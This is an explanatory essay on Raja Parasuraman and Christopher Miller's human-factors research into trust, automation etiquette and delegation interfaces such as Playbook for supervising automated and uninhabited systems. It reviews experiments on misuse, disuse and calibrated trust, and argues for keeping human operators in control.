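# Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller on trust, etiquette and delegation in automated systems

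## The problem of supervising capable machines

Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment they can work with well. One branch deals with automation, meaning machines and software that gather information, choose among options or carry out actions that a person would otherwise handle. Examples include autopilots, power-plant alarms and missile-defence computers. The people in charge of such machines rarely operate them by hand. Instead, they start the machines, monitor them and must know when to intervene.

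Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller wrote several papers together on how people supervise machines, including one on trust and etiquette in 2004 and one on delegation in 2007. Parasuraman, a cognitive scientist, taught at the Catholic University of America in Washington from 1982 to 2004 and then at George Mason University. He directed George Mason's human factors programme and a centre for neuroergonomics, the study of the brain at work, according to the university's *In Memoriam* (2015). He died in March 2015. When the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) asked him for his main contributions, he listed vigilance (how well people keep watching for rare signals) first, then trust, complacency and the design of automation. Miller's background was in design. He worked on cockpit systems at Honeywell in Minneapolis and later at Smart Information Flow Technologies, a company in the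 same city.

In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) asked whether the way a machine communicates affects how much people trust it and how well they perform with it, even where mistakes are dangerous. In their 2007 paper on delegation, they asked how a person can instruct capable automation much as a supervisor instructs a human subordinate, in as much or as little detail as the moment allows. Both papers are about machines without faces or personalities. In 2004 they described their subject as "complex and largely unpersonified machines", which makes it less obvious that manners should matter.

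### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets tasks for a machine, watches it and steps in when necessary, without steering each action. For example, a soldier on foot might use four uninhabited aircraft to check whether the road ahead is clear. Flying them by hand, the soldier could control only one at a time, and it would take their full attention. Under supervisory control, the soldier assigns each aircraft a stretch of road and the onboard software does the flying. The soldier checks a display occasionally and intervenes if a camera picks up something odd or an aircraft runs low on fuel.

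A soldier can now manage four aircraft, but the job has changed, and it is seldom the soldier's only one. In *Delegation Architectures* (2005), Miller pointed out that the soldier may also be exploring a building, talking to headquarters by radio or avoiding enemy fire. Giving the aircraft instructions or checking on them takes time from those other tasks.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Michael Barnes and Keryl Cosenzo (2007) thought that soldiers could not leave the aircraft unsupervised, at least in combat, because commanders change their goals, friendly troops turn up in the wrong place, and events occur that no programmer foresaw. Parasuraman and his colleagues concluded that people will always keep the power to override lethal systems. They also expected control of robotic vehicles to pass from a few specially trained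 soldiers to many ordinary ones, whose workload would rise and fall unpredictably. These soldiers can neither leave the machine alone nor attend to it all the time, so a good deal depends on how they judge when to rely on it.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) gave these errors their standard names, misuse and disuse, in *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, which leads people to stop checking it or to accept its bad advice. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. John Lee and Katrina See (2004) gave an example of each in *Trust in automation*. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground.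 In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and that an alarm always detects it but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. Over 1,000 flights, crews hear about eleven alarms, ten of them false. The same alarm looks excellent on a test bench because faults are common there. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm in service is responding sensibly to experience, but it will also ignore the alarm when the fault is real.

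Parasuraman and Riley had a further category, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. They argued that abuse promotes misuse and disuse. An operator who misses a failure after hours of watching an uneventful screen has made a mistake in a job that someone else designed.

Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve" a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. This definition separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot and still not engage it, because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it, so how often people switch a system on is only a rough guide to how far they trust it.

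On this definition, trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See plotted a person's trust against the automation's capability. Calibrated trust, which matches how well the machine performs, lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They also described trust as having low resolution when a system improves from poor to excellent and the operator's opinion of it barely changes. A pilot who trusts the autopilot to hold altitude but not to land in a crosswind has trust with high functional specificity, and is probably better off than a pilot with a single opinion of the whole machine.

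Designers therefore need operators' trust to match what the machine deserves, even though operators lack the time to study how it works. Encouraging operators to trust automation more would have helped in the paper mills but done harm on the *Royal Majesty*.

### Levels of automation

The harm from badly calibrated trust depends on how much the machine does. A level of automation describes how a person and a machine divide the work and the decisions. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, their sensors and their mechanical arms. It has ten steps, which later papers usually give in roughly this form:

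1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
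9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without reference to the person.

The move from step 5 to step 6 matters a lot to a busy supervisor. At step 5 the machine acts only after the person approves, so a soldier under fire holds up all four aircraft. At step 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and the same soldier may discover that the time for a veto has run out.

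The scale has a gap, which Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, described clearly. It ranks the machine's authority, and has little to say about what the machine is doing with it. A system at step 7 might be adjusting a throttle or choosing a target. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had partly filled the gap in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages and allowing each its own level. With the soldier's aircraft, the stages look like this:

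- **Acquiring information:** software points the cameras and decides which stretch of road to scan next.
- **Analysing information:** software combines sightings from several aircraft into a single track of a moving truck and predicts where the truck will be in five minutes.
- **Deciding:** software recommends which aircraft should follow the truck.
- **Acting:** software flies that aircraft along the route.

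Real systems use different levels of automation for different stages. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite the US Army's THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles. Its level of automation is fairly high in the first three stages but low in the action stage, so a person keeps control over executing the action.

According to the guidelines accompanying the 2000 model, designers can highly automate how a system gathers and analyses information, provided the software is reliable. When lives are at stake, they should automate decisions only moderately and leave the final choice to a person. Experimental evidence supports this distinction. In a 1990 air-defence study by Crocoll and Coury, imperfect automation did more harm when it recommended how to identify a target than when it only supplied information about the target's status.

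Rovira and colleagues ran a fuller test in 2007, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe at length. Participants looked at a simulated battlefield, picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. In one condition the software listed the possible pairings with relevant facts, such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. In the others it ranked all the pairings, offered the best three or named only the best one. The decision aid was correct in either 80% or 60% of cases.

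When the advice was right, all the aids helped and people decided faster. Recommendations helped more than information alone, and the single best answer helped most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply under all three kinds of recommendation, but not for people who had only the information. The drop was larger with the 80% reliable aid than with the 60% reliable one. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation. The more reliable an imperfect aid is, the less often people see it fail, and the less ready they are when it does.

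It does not follow that the worse aid is the better one. An aid that is right four times in five may well come out ahead on average, and whether that is good enough depends on the cost of the fifth case, which in a battlefield engagement could be an attack on the wrong target. The result does show that improving the machine will not by itself produce calibrated trust. Something has to tell the person which case is the bad one, or at least keep the person thinking about it. (Miller and Parasuraman returned to levels of automation in 2007 and replaced the four stages with a full hierarchy of tasks.)

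### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

Miller's interest in both etiquette and delegation dates back to work on a helicopter cockpit. In the 1990s the US Army spent $80 million over five years on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a set of software aids for a future attack and scout helicopter. In *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, Miller and Matthew Hannen (1999) explain that an "associate" should cover roughly the same range of activities as a human expert, taking the initiative when necessary but generally following the human's lead.

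Miller worked on the part that managed the cockpit displays. It kept a running model of the crew's current tasks and rearranged the screens to suit them. When an unexpected enemy appeared, for example, it removed navigation symbols from the map, displayed the threat and the range of its weapons, and zoomed in. To do this, the software had to infer what the pilots were doing. Its sensors could not detect small-arms fire, so it inferred that the crew had met the enemy from a pattern of evasive turns, weapon movements and radio calls.

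Such an inference can be wrong, and then the screens change at a bad moment. Miller recalled in a later chapter that pilots also thought the early versions stepped in to help far more readily than necessary. He and his colleagues had noticed that pilots in two-person crews spent nearly a third of their time coordinating with each other, discussing their intentions and what they planned to do next. The associate acted on the crew's plans without taking part in that discussion.

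So the designers gave the associate a modest way to communicate with the pilots, through four small text buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. The buttons showed the associate's current estimate of the mission phase and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate itself. If an entry was wrong, the pilot pressed the button and changed it.

Miller and Hannen report a test in early 1998 with eight pilots, in four crews, in a full mission simulator. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four long missions, half of them with the associate and half with the same advanced sensors and equipment but no associate. The pilots rated the four entries on the display between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, where 4 meant "of considerable use". Their average workload rating was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant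 difference. The pilots could switch off any of the display-management functions before or during the long missions, but all eight left everything on. They did so even though the system, which seldom missed an encounter with the enemy, occasionally classified them as responding to a threat when they meant to fly past it.

Miller later wrote that adding the display "seems to have" improved the performance of crew and machine together and brought larger gains in acceptance. The 1999 paper supports the claim about acceptance better than the one about performance. It contains only the pilots' ratings, since the team was still analysing the objective data, and the pilots did not rate their own performance significantly higher with the associate. No crew flew with the associate but without the four buttons, so the lower workload can be attributed only to the two together. Miller and Hannen only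 suggested that the display, together with the system's predictability, may have made pilots more willing to tolerate its occasional mistakes.

That is thin evidence for a theory, but it was a good source of questions, because the buttons did two jobs. Pilots could read on them what the system took them to be doing, as a crew member would have told them, and could press one to tell the system what to do instead. The first job raised the question of how a machine should address a person, which is the subject of the 2004 paper and its experiment on diagnosing engine faults. The 2007 paper is about how a person should instruct a machine, and by then the four buttons had developed into an interface called Playbook.

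## How a machine's manner affects trust and performance

In *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself*, Miller (2000) told a symposium on adaptive user interfaces (AUIs) that machines can have bad manners. AUIs are screens and controls that rearrange themselves to suit the user's situation. Miller later recalled complaining that many of them behaved like small children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do and continuing long after it had stopped being useful.

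### Two senses of etiquette

Miller distinguished two senses of "etiquette" in his account of a 2002 symposium (in Ohsawa, McBurney and Parsons, 2003, *Symposia Reports*). The first is a set of dos and don'ts, often unspoken, that allows people to read intent from conduct. Someone who gives a present and gets no thanks, for example, will suspect it was unwelcome. The second is consideration for others, which makes dealings pleasant, and people feel insulted when it is missing. Automation etiquette covers both senses. It is the conduct people expect of a machine in a given role, including when and how it communicates.

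Etiquette is broader than politeness and sometimes conflicts with it. In *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) give the example of interrupting an airline pilot during a landing, which is wrong for a baseball score but right for a landing-gear fault. Delaying the fault warning until a pause would be more polite, but worse etiquette than interrupting bluntly.

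A cockpit system can break etiquette by staying silent, even if it has no personality. In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* (2001), Funk and Miller argued that software that infers a pilot's intentions and silently acts on them acts as a "strong but silent" partner, and research on human flight crews had already shown that such partners cause trouble. They asked whether a fighter pilot in combat would trust an agent that always provided information silently, even if it had never been wrong.

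Parasuraman and Miller gave the everyday example of a car with an intelligent navigation aid. The driver mentions to someone that they need milk, and plans to stop at a shop. The aid then tells the driver to turn right. If the display hasn't changed, the driver can't tell whether the aid has taken the shop into account or is still following the old route. The instruction may be correct, but the driver has little reason to follow it. The aid has failed at etiquette, which here means making its intent clear rather than being polite.

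The software in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate scored possible screen layouts, and a layout lost marks for "poor form" if it put information where the pilot did not expect it. The software could still choose that layout if the gains were large enough. Funk and Miller thought some surprises were unavoidable. When a system has to adapt to complicated situations, either the person manages the changes, which adds to their workload, or the automation does, which makes it less predictable.

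One could object that this is ordinary good design under a fancier name. A panel at the 2002 symposium debated this objection, and most participants thought the etiquette perspective added something. Still, the objection has some merit, since designers valued predictable layouts and visible status long before anyone called them manners. The etiquette perspective is useful if it also predicts that a machine's manner will change how much people trust and use it, even when the quality of its advice stays the same.

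### From manner to trust to performance

The proposed mechanism starts from Lee and See's account of three ways people form trust. People can analyse how a system works and how often it has been right. They can judge by analogy whether it behaves as someone competent in its role would. Or they can go by how it feels to deal with. A soldier supervising four aircraft has little time for analysis, and complex adaptive software would be hard to analyse anyway. The soldier's trust will therefore depend more on analogy and feeling, and the machine's manner affects both.

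Trust in turn affects how much people rely on a machine, so a pilot who finds an engine-monitoring aid irritating may ignore its advice. Whether that hurts performance depends on how good the advice is.

A machine's manner can also affect performance independently of trust. An interruption distracts people from the task, whatever they think of the machine. Miller listed perceived workload and confidence alongside trust among the things a machine's manner can alter. So when people perform better with a well-mannered aid, trust may not be the reason.

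### The engine-fault experiment

In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller tested the idea on 16 people, some of whom were general aviation pilots. The participants worked on simulated flight tasks while an automated aid gave them information and advice about engine malfunctions. The experimenters independently varied whether the aid was right 60% or 80% of the time and whether its etiquette was good or bad.

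Bad etiquette in this experiment meant intruding with recommendations and making impatient queries, rather than insulting people. A participant busy with one check might find the aid already pressing for another. The aid with good etiquette was patient and did not interrupt. This makes the experiment a fair test for unpersonified machines, since an aid can interrupt and hurry people without being presented as a person.

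Participants diagnosed faults better and trusted the aid more when it had good etiquette. Good etiquette made work with the 60% reliable aid more efficient, and the 80% reliable aid lost some of its value when its etiquette was bad. Participants using the 60% aid with good etiquette diagnosed faults nearly as well as those using the 80% aid with bad etiquette, and they trusted and used their aid about as much.

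That is a large effect. Over 100 engine faults, an aid that is 80% reliable gives the right advice 20 more times than one that is 60% reliable, and gives the wrong advice half as often. The estimate is rough, because a sample of 16 can easily hide a sizeable difference between two conditions that look alike. The experiment is decent evidence that manner can matter as much as a big change in reliability, but a designer should not assume that manner is always worth 20 points of reliability.

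Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, pointed out further gaps. Parasuraman and Miller had used only a high-stakes task, so the result might not apply to everyday software. They had not compared an aid that supplies information with one that recommends a decision, although earlier work on the four stages of automation suggested that the two affect people differently. They also had not explored how workload influences the effect of etiquette.

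### Useful automation or undeserved trust

The result is encouraging for designers whose useful products go unused. An aid that is right most of the time does no good if operators switch it off because it nags, and improving its manners may be much easier than raising its accuracy. On this view, the problem was the bad-mannered aid that was right 80% of the time, because people made too little use of its good advice, which is called disuse.

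But the same results are also an example of misuse. If people trust a well-mannered aid that is right 60% of the time as much as a bad-mannered one that is right 80% of the time, they trust the first too much, the second too little, or both. Suppose pilots accept nine in ten diagnoses from either aid without checking. Over 100 faults, they would accept 36 wrong diagnoses from the well-mannered aid and 18 from the other.

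Good manners improved the participants' diagnoses as well as their trust. This counts against the gloomier reading, because diagnoses would be expected to get worse if politeness had merely lulled people into accepting bad advice. However, a patient aid might raise average performance by leaving people free to work when it is right, and still make them slower to notice when it is wrong, which is when their performance matters most. Scoring the trials with wrong advice separately, as Rovira and colleagues did in their battlefield study, would show whether this happens.

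Miller's recommendations allow for this risk. His part of the report by Ohsawa and colleagues played down politeness for aviation, power generation and military systems. He wrote that the important job of etiquette in those systems is to show accurately what the system intends, how accurate it is and how far people should trust it. By that reasoning, an aid that is right 60% of the time should make that level of reliability clear, perhaps by offering its diagnosis as a possibility to check. In his later chapter, Miller advised designers to expect people to respond socially to complex machines, and to encourage or discourage that response as the situation requires.

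This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a manufacturer gains from a product that people trust and may gain little from one that makes its weaknesses obvious. Participants at the symposium had already discussed how people could use digital "cons" to exploit the expectations that etiquette creates. Parasuraman and Miller's later work on delegation offers another way to shape trust, through the instructions that a person gives the machine.

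### Managing interruptions

Later experimenters kept the word "etiquette", but some varied when a machine interrupts, and others varied its tone of voice or the wording of its feedback. An interruption competes with the task for attention, whereas a rude voice may give the same advice at the same moment as a friendly one, and a blaming message after an error arrives after the decision has been made. None of these studies directly replicates the 2004 experiment, so opposite results don't necessarily contradict it.

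Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues addressed the original concern with timing most closely. They built a wearable system for foot soldiers, the Communications Scheduler, meant to handle radio messages as a good administrative assistant would. A cap recorded electrical activity in the brain, a patch recorded heart activity, and software used both to classify the wearer's mental workload as high or low. The system did not intervene when workload was low. When workload was high, it sent low-priority messages to a handheld computer as text and played a louder tone before high-priority ones.

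The designers also had to decide when the system should stop diverting messages. If it had stopped as soon as workload fell, soldiers would have heard new messages before reading the earlier ones that explained them. So it kept diverting messages until workload was low and the soldier had read the backlog and pressed a button to confirm this.

Dorneich and colleagues tested the system outdoors on eight male volunteers without military experience. Each played a platoon leader, walking a route while keeping count of reported soldiers and civilians, tracking three squads and answering arithmetic problems. They received 3.8 messages a minute in the quiet condition and 8.7 in the busy one. In the busy condition, they also had to keep up with low-priority messages about the overall mission.

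In the busy condition, the volunteers were significantly better at counting and at sending the right squad forward when the Scheduler was available. They also responded to the arithmetic alerts in 3.8 seconds on average instead of 8.6, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the quiet condition, the Scheduler made no significant difference to any of these tasks.

But the Scheduler also made the volunteers lose track of the wider situation. With it, they correctly answered none of the questions about the low-priority messages, compared with 30% without it, because they never got round to reading those messages. This matters because a commander who doesn't know where friendly troops are may fire on them. The researchers had expected the system to improve the important tasks, but they were wrong to predict that it wouldn't harm the others. The comparison uses data from only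 five of the eight volunteers and a three-question quiz, though a fall to zero is hard to dismiss.

This supports part of the 2004 finding, since fewer interruptions helped people do their main work. It also suggests that much of the benefit may come through attention, and less through trust. It complicates the idea of good manners, because a system that holds back messages has to determine which ones its user can safely miss. In the experiment, the people who wrote the script had labelled every message in advance. A system in the field would have to set the priorities itself, and would sometimes get them wrong.

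### Rude voices and blaming messages

Experiments on rudeness itself have had mixed results. Guyton cites a 2006 study by Miller and colleagues in which rude automation reduced compliance and trust and affected perceived workload. Guyton also cites a 2018 study by Yang and Dorneich in which automated tutors with well-designed etiquette improved students' motivation, confidence and performance. Parasuraman was involved in an experiment that had the opposite result.

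de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009), in *Could you be a little nicer?*, asked 14 participants to monitor a group of unmanned vehicles in a firefighting simulation and send them to rescue locations on request. An automated assistant recommended what to do in either a friendly or a rude tone of voice, and was either 60% or 80% reliable. In the preliminary results, participants were more accurate when the voice was rude. Their awareness of the situation, which the experimenters checked with questions during the task, was lower with the friendly 60% aid than in any other condition.

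If good manners can earn an aid undeserved trust, one would expect to see this with a friendly but unreliable aid. People who trust an aid too much tend to stop checking things themselves, so the drop in awareness fits this worry fairly well. The result is only suggestive, because the study had 14 participants and the analysis was preliminary. There are also other possible explanations, such as a rude voice keeping people alert.

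Guyton ran a much larger test, with 208 undergraduates working online from home, and analysed the results of 204. He used a later version of the battlefield task that Rovira and colleagues had developed. Half the students played a battlefield commander and matched friendly units to the nearest enemy units. The others did the same puzzle as taxi dispatchers, matching taxis to customers. Every student made 200 decisions in four blocks of 50, with ten seconds per decision. An automated assistant listed the possible pairs, either unsorted or ranked from best to worst, and was 60% or 80% reliable. Each student worked with all four combinations of list type and reliability, but only one style of etiquette.

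Etiquette in this study meant the message that appeared after each decision. In the good condition, a correct answer brought praise such as "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up", and an error brought an apology and encouragement. In the bad condition, a correct answer brought only "correct answer", and an error brought blame in red text, such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

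The taxi dispatchers chose correctly 68.9% of the time with bad etiquette and 64.3% with good. The battlefield commanders' scores barely differed, at 65.3% with bad etiquette and 65.6% with good. Etiquette had no effect on how quickly people decided in either task. Guyton had predicted that good etiquette would improve performance, and he suggested several reasons for the opposite result: the curt messages were easier to take in, the red ones drew attention, and blame may have raised the students' arousal or made them want to beat the machine. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the blaming messages differed from the friendly ones in length and colour as well as courtesy.

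Guyton's analysis also overstates the certainty of any difference between the two etiquette groups. It treated the four blocks from each student as if they came from four different people, and so counted over 800 independent observations from only 204 students. Scores from the same person tend to resemble each other. A standard correction divides the test statistic for the taxi result, 7.42, by 1 + 3*r*, where *r* is the typical correlation between two blocks by the same student. If *r* exceeds about 0.3, the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation that high would be unremarkable for one person doing the same puzzle four times.

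The lack of an effect in the military task is also weak evidence about real high-stakes work, because the students were at home computers and no real soldiers were at risk. They rated the military task as only slightly more critical than the taxi one, 14.8 against 13.9 on a three-question scale.

The two etiquette groups had almost identical total trust scores. They differed on one of the four questions, which asked how confident people were that they could do the task without the aid. The average answer was 66.7 out of 100 with good etiquette and 62.8 with bad. This question is about trust in oneself, and a person who feels able to manage alone has, if anything, less need of the machine, but Guyton counted the difference as higher trust in the well-mannered automation. For the ranked lists alone, students reported relying on the aid more when it had bad etiquette, at 59.8 compared with 53.

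*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, the version of the study published in 2024, concludes from this pattern that bad etiquette increased reliance and automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice in place of one's own judgement. This improved performance with the most capable aid, which ranked the options and was right 80% of the time. It also lowered people's self-confidence and raised their workload.

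If this is right, a machine's manner can affect how much people rely on it without changing how much they trust it. Blame can make people doubt themselves and so follow the aid. This helps when the aid is mostly right and its errors do little harm. But the reliance is no better calibrated than the trust a polite aid might win, because in neither case has the person learned anything about when the machine is wrong. Guyton suggested that neutral or slightly rude automation might curb overconfidence in new users during training. A trainer who tried this would be assuming that the aid was accurate enough to justify the extra reliance, and the trainees might find the work harder.

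## How a delegation interface works

Even a machine that times its messages well may give its operator no good way to tell it what to do. Miller and Parasuraman addressed this problem in their 2007 paper on delegation. Their solution was Playbook, which Miller and his colleagues had named after a sports team's shared book of rehearsed moves.

### Fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation

Designers of fixed automation decide in advance which tasks the machine does. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* gives a cockpit example of the trouble this can cause. A crew programs a route into the flight management system, which then does much of the flying. If controllers change the runway in the last minutes of the descent, the crew must reprogram the system, which is a lot of work at a very bad time. Fixed automation can also leave operators out of practice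 and less aware of what is going on.

The alternative is to let the division of work change during operation. Adaptive automation determines when to take over a task or hand it back, while adaptable automation leaves that decision to the person. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which rearranged the cockpit displays by itself, was largely adaptive.

There is decent evidence for adaptive automation. In 1997, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers an aid that worked out descent paths for aircraft. Judging by their pupils and heartbeat, the controllers had a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. Parasuraman's group had a similar result in 2007 with people supervising an uninhabited aircraft and a ground vehicle in a simulated reconnaissance mission. If participants were noticing fewer than half of the changes on a map, software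 took over identifying targets. They then noticed more changes than when the software took over at a set point, regardless of how well they were doing.

Neither experiment included operators who chose when to use the automation, so the results aren't evidence against adaptable systems. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo thought that operators who valued their manual skill might refuse to let a computer decide when to automate. They also took seriously Billings and Woods's 1994 warning that users may be unable to predict what an adaptive system will do. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, argued in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007) that the harm from this unpredictability may outweigh the benefit of the automation if the system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge.

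An adaptive system also faces the practical problem of detecting when a person is struggling. Performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change. Physiological measures respond faster, but by 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they would work in rough field conditions.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended that adaptive systems at first either ask permission before taking over or give notice and let the operator refuse. They made an exception for threats to the crew's safety, where the system could respond without asking.

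### Competence, workload and unpredictability

Letting the operator choose makes the system more predictable but, as Funk and Miller had noted, adds to the operator's workload.

In 2007, Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off between the competence of the person and machine together, the operator's workload, and how unpredictable the system is to the operator. They drew it as a triangle. To reach a given level of competence, the operator has to accept some mix of workload and unpredictability, and reducing one usually increases the other.

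Suppose a soldier has four aircraft watching a road, and one runs low on fuel and has to fly home. If the software moves the other three to cover the gap, the soldier has no work to do but may later find an aircraft in an unexpected place. If the soldier moves them, there is no surprise, but it may take a minute the soldier can't spare. If the other three stay where they are, the soldier avoids both the work and the surprise, but a quarter of the road goes unwatched.

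Miller and Parasuraman thought that better design could sometimes reduce both workload and unpredictability, which is roughly the purpose of a delegation interface. For example, the soldier might have a single command for covering a gap and see the new routes on the map before the aircraft turn. Some unpredictability remains, because a soldier who gives the command without further detail lets the software choose the routes. But the soldier can decide how much to leave to the software for each task.

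### Delegation and plays

Human supervisors face this trade-off too, and they handle it by delegating. A supervisor gives a subordinate a task, resources and some authority to decide how to do it, but remains responsible for the outcome. Miller wrote in *Delegation Architectures* that the subordinate must know the work, and that the supervisor must know the subordinate's limits and give fuller instructions when in doubt. They must also share a language for tasks, goals and constraints that they can use in a hurry.

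Sports teams have such a language in their plays. A play is a named task template that fixes a goal and a range of acceptable methods but leaves the details open. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) gave the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The number of runners, their routes and the choice of receiver are open. Running with the ball instead would not be a Hail Mary, even if it gained as much ground. A captain can call the play quickly by name, or take longer and tell four particular players where to run.

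A delegation interface gives a doubtful operator an option besides switching the machine off. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, mentioned lack of trust as one reason to give more detailed instructions. A soldier who doubts that the aircraft can find a safe route can specify the route and delegate everything else. With fixed automation, the same doubt could easily lead to disuse.

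### The parts of Playbook

Playbook's three main parts are the operator's interface, a shared task model and a planner. Two other components carry out the plan, one adjusting it during execution and the other controlling the vehicles.

The operator gives instructions through the interface, which can differ a lot from job to job. Someone planning a mission on the ground may work with a map and a large diagram of tasks, while a pilot in flight may just order an uninhabited wingman to reconnoitre an area. Freedy and colleagues designed a delegation interface with a "Courteous Intelligent Robotic Agent", which suggests the operator's next step and draws attention to critical problems. The operator can turn the agent off.

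Whatever it looks like, the interface expresses the operator's choices in terms of the shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that the person and the machine both use to give and interpret instructions. In Miller and colleagues' example, a ground attack must include flying in ("ingress"), attacking the target and flying out ("egress"). It may also include suppressing the enemy's defences, for which the model has three methods: artillery, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The model also fixes the order of some steps. Take-off comes first, and if the aircraft assemble, they do so before flying to the objective.

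The hierarchy has to stop at some level of detail. An operator will rarely want to go below commands such as "move to this position" or "achieve this speed", but the software also has to work out flap and trim settings. Miller and colleagues imagined a plan so complete that it set the flaps to 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 13:42. Such a plan would be useless, because circumstances would change before the aircraft left the ground. A practical plan leaves many choices open and contains just enough detail for the software to work out the rest.

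The planner, which Miller and colleagues called the Mission Analysis Component, either checks or completes the operator's partial plan. To check a plan, it determines whether the aircraft can carry it out with the time and resources available. It can also grey out options that the operator's earlier choices have made impossible. To complete a plan, it breaks each unfinished task into subtasks and selects the best combination it finds, judged by the resources used. It must keep everything the operator specified or report why it cannot produce a workable plan. The interface then displays the result, and the operator can accept it or retract some choices and try again.

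The finished plan then goes to the event-handling component, which makes small moment-to-moment adjustments during the mission. It passes instructions to the control algorithms, which operate the vehicle. For real-time use, Miller wanted the planner to also keep monitoring events and report when a headwind, a breakdown or enemy action had made the plan impossible to carry out.

Miller labelled the plans "provably correct" and the adjustments "provably safe" in his diagram of the system. Such a proof can cover only what the software represents, so a plan might satisfy every constraint and still take an aircraft over a gun that nobody has entered on the map.

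### Five ways to delegate

Miller distinguished five kinds of instruction, which an operator can combine. Each one gives the subordinate a different duty.

| Instruction | Example | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put this airfield out of action. | Achieve it by any means available, or report that this is impossible. |
| Plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission. | Follow the plan if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible. |
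| Things to avoid | Do not fly through this valley. | Avoid them if possible, and report if not. |
| Stipulations | Use this staging point. | Include them if possible, and report if not. |
| Priorities | Requests from this unit matter most. | Make the choices that score best on those priorities. |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the aircraft fly the airfield-denial mission as instructed but the runway survives. They have done what the operator asked if the instruction was a plan, but if it was a goal, the software must look for another way to achieve it. Giving a goal therefore makes it easier to recover from setbacks, but the operator has less idea of what the aircraft will do.

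The early Playbook prototypes implemented only plans and stipulations. Miller expected that letting users specify things to avoid would be fairly easy, mainly requiring a change to the interface. Adding goals required changing the task model, which listed actions but only implied their purpose.

Priorities came from a separate system that allocated bandwidth on a battlefield. Commanders cannot foresee every request, so they assign values to types of request in advance. Requests for weather information might be worth 0.2 in general, but 0.8 when a reconnaissance task needs it sent from a particular satellite to a particular division. The software checks each request against these rules in order, usually from the most specific to the least, and applies the first that fits.

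Each commander also has superiors with their own priorities. In Miller's example, one commander values a request at 0.9 and the next one up values it at 0.5. The rule at that step is to use the superior's figure, so the request is now worth 0.5. A third commander, higher still, values it at 0.7, and the rule there is to average the two figures, which gives 0.6. The result depends on these rules as much as on the values. A plain average of all three figures would be 0.7, but under Miller's rules the first commander's 0.9 has no effect.

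### Planning an airfield mission

Miller and Parasuraman illustrated Playbook in 2007 with a prototype for planning uninhabited aircraft missions. Miller and colleagues had gone through an example step by step in 2002, using a prototype for planning on the ground.

The operator starts by choosing one of three mission types: interdiction, airfield denial or suppression of enemy air defences. For airfield denial, the task model already contains the main phases of the mission, but the operator must supply four locations: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator selects each item from a menu and marks it on a map.

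After that, the operator can press a button labelled "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner, including the choice of aircraft. A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections in all. An operator with more time or firmer views can open the ingress task and choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed. They can also restrict the altitude at take-off, add waypoints or pick individual aircraft, and can press "Finish Plan" whenever they have specified enough.

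Now suppose the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel. The planner reports that it cannot make a workable plan within the operator's instructions. It does not substitute a nearer target, because the target is a stipulation. The operator has to decide what to give up, and might move the staging point or call off the mission.

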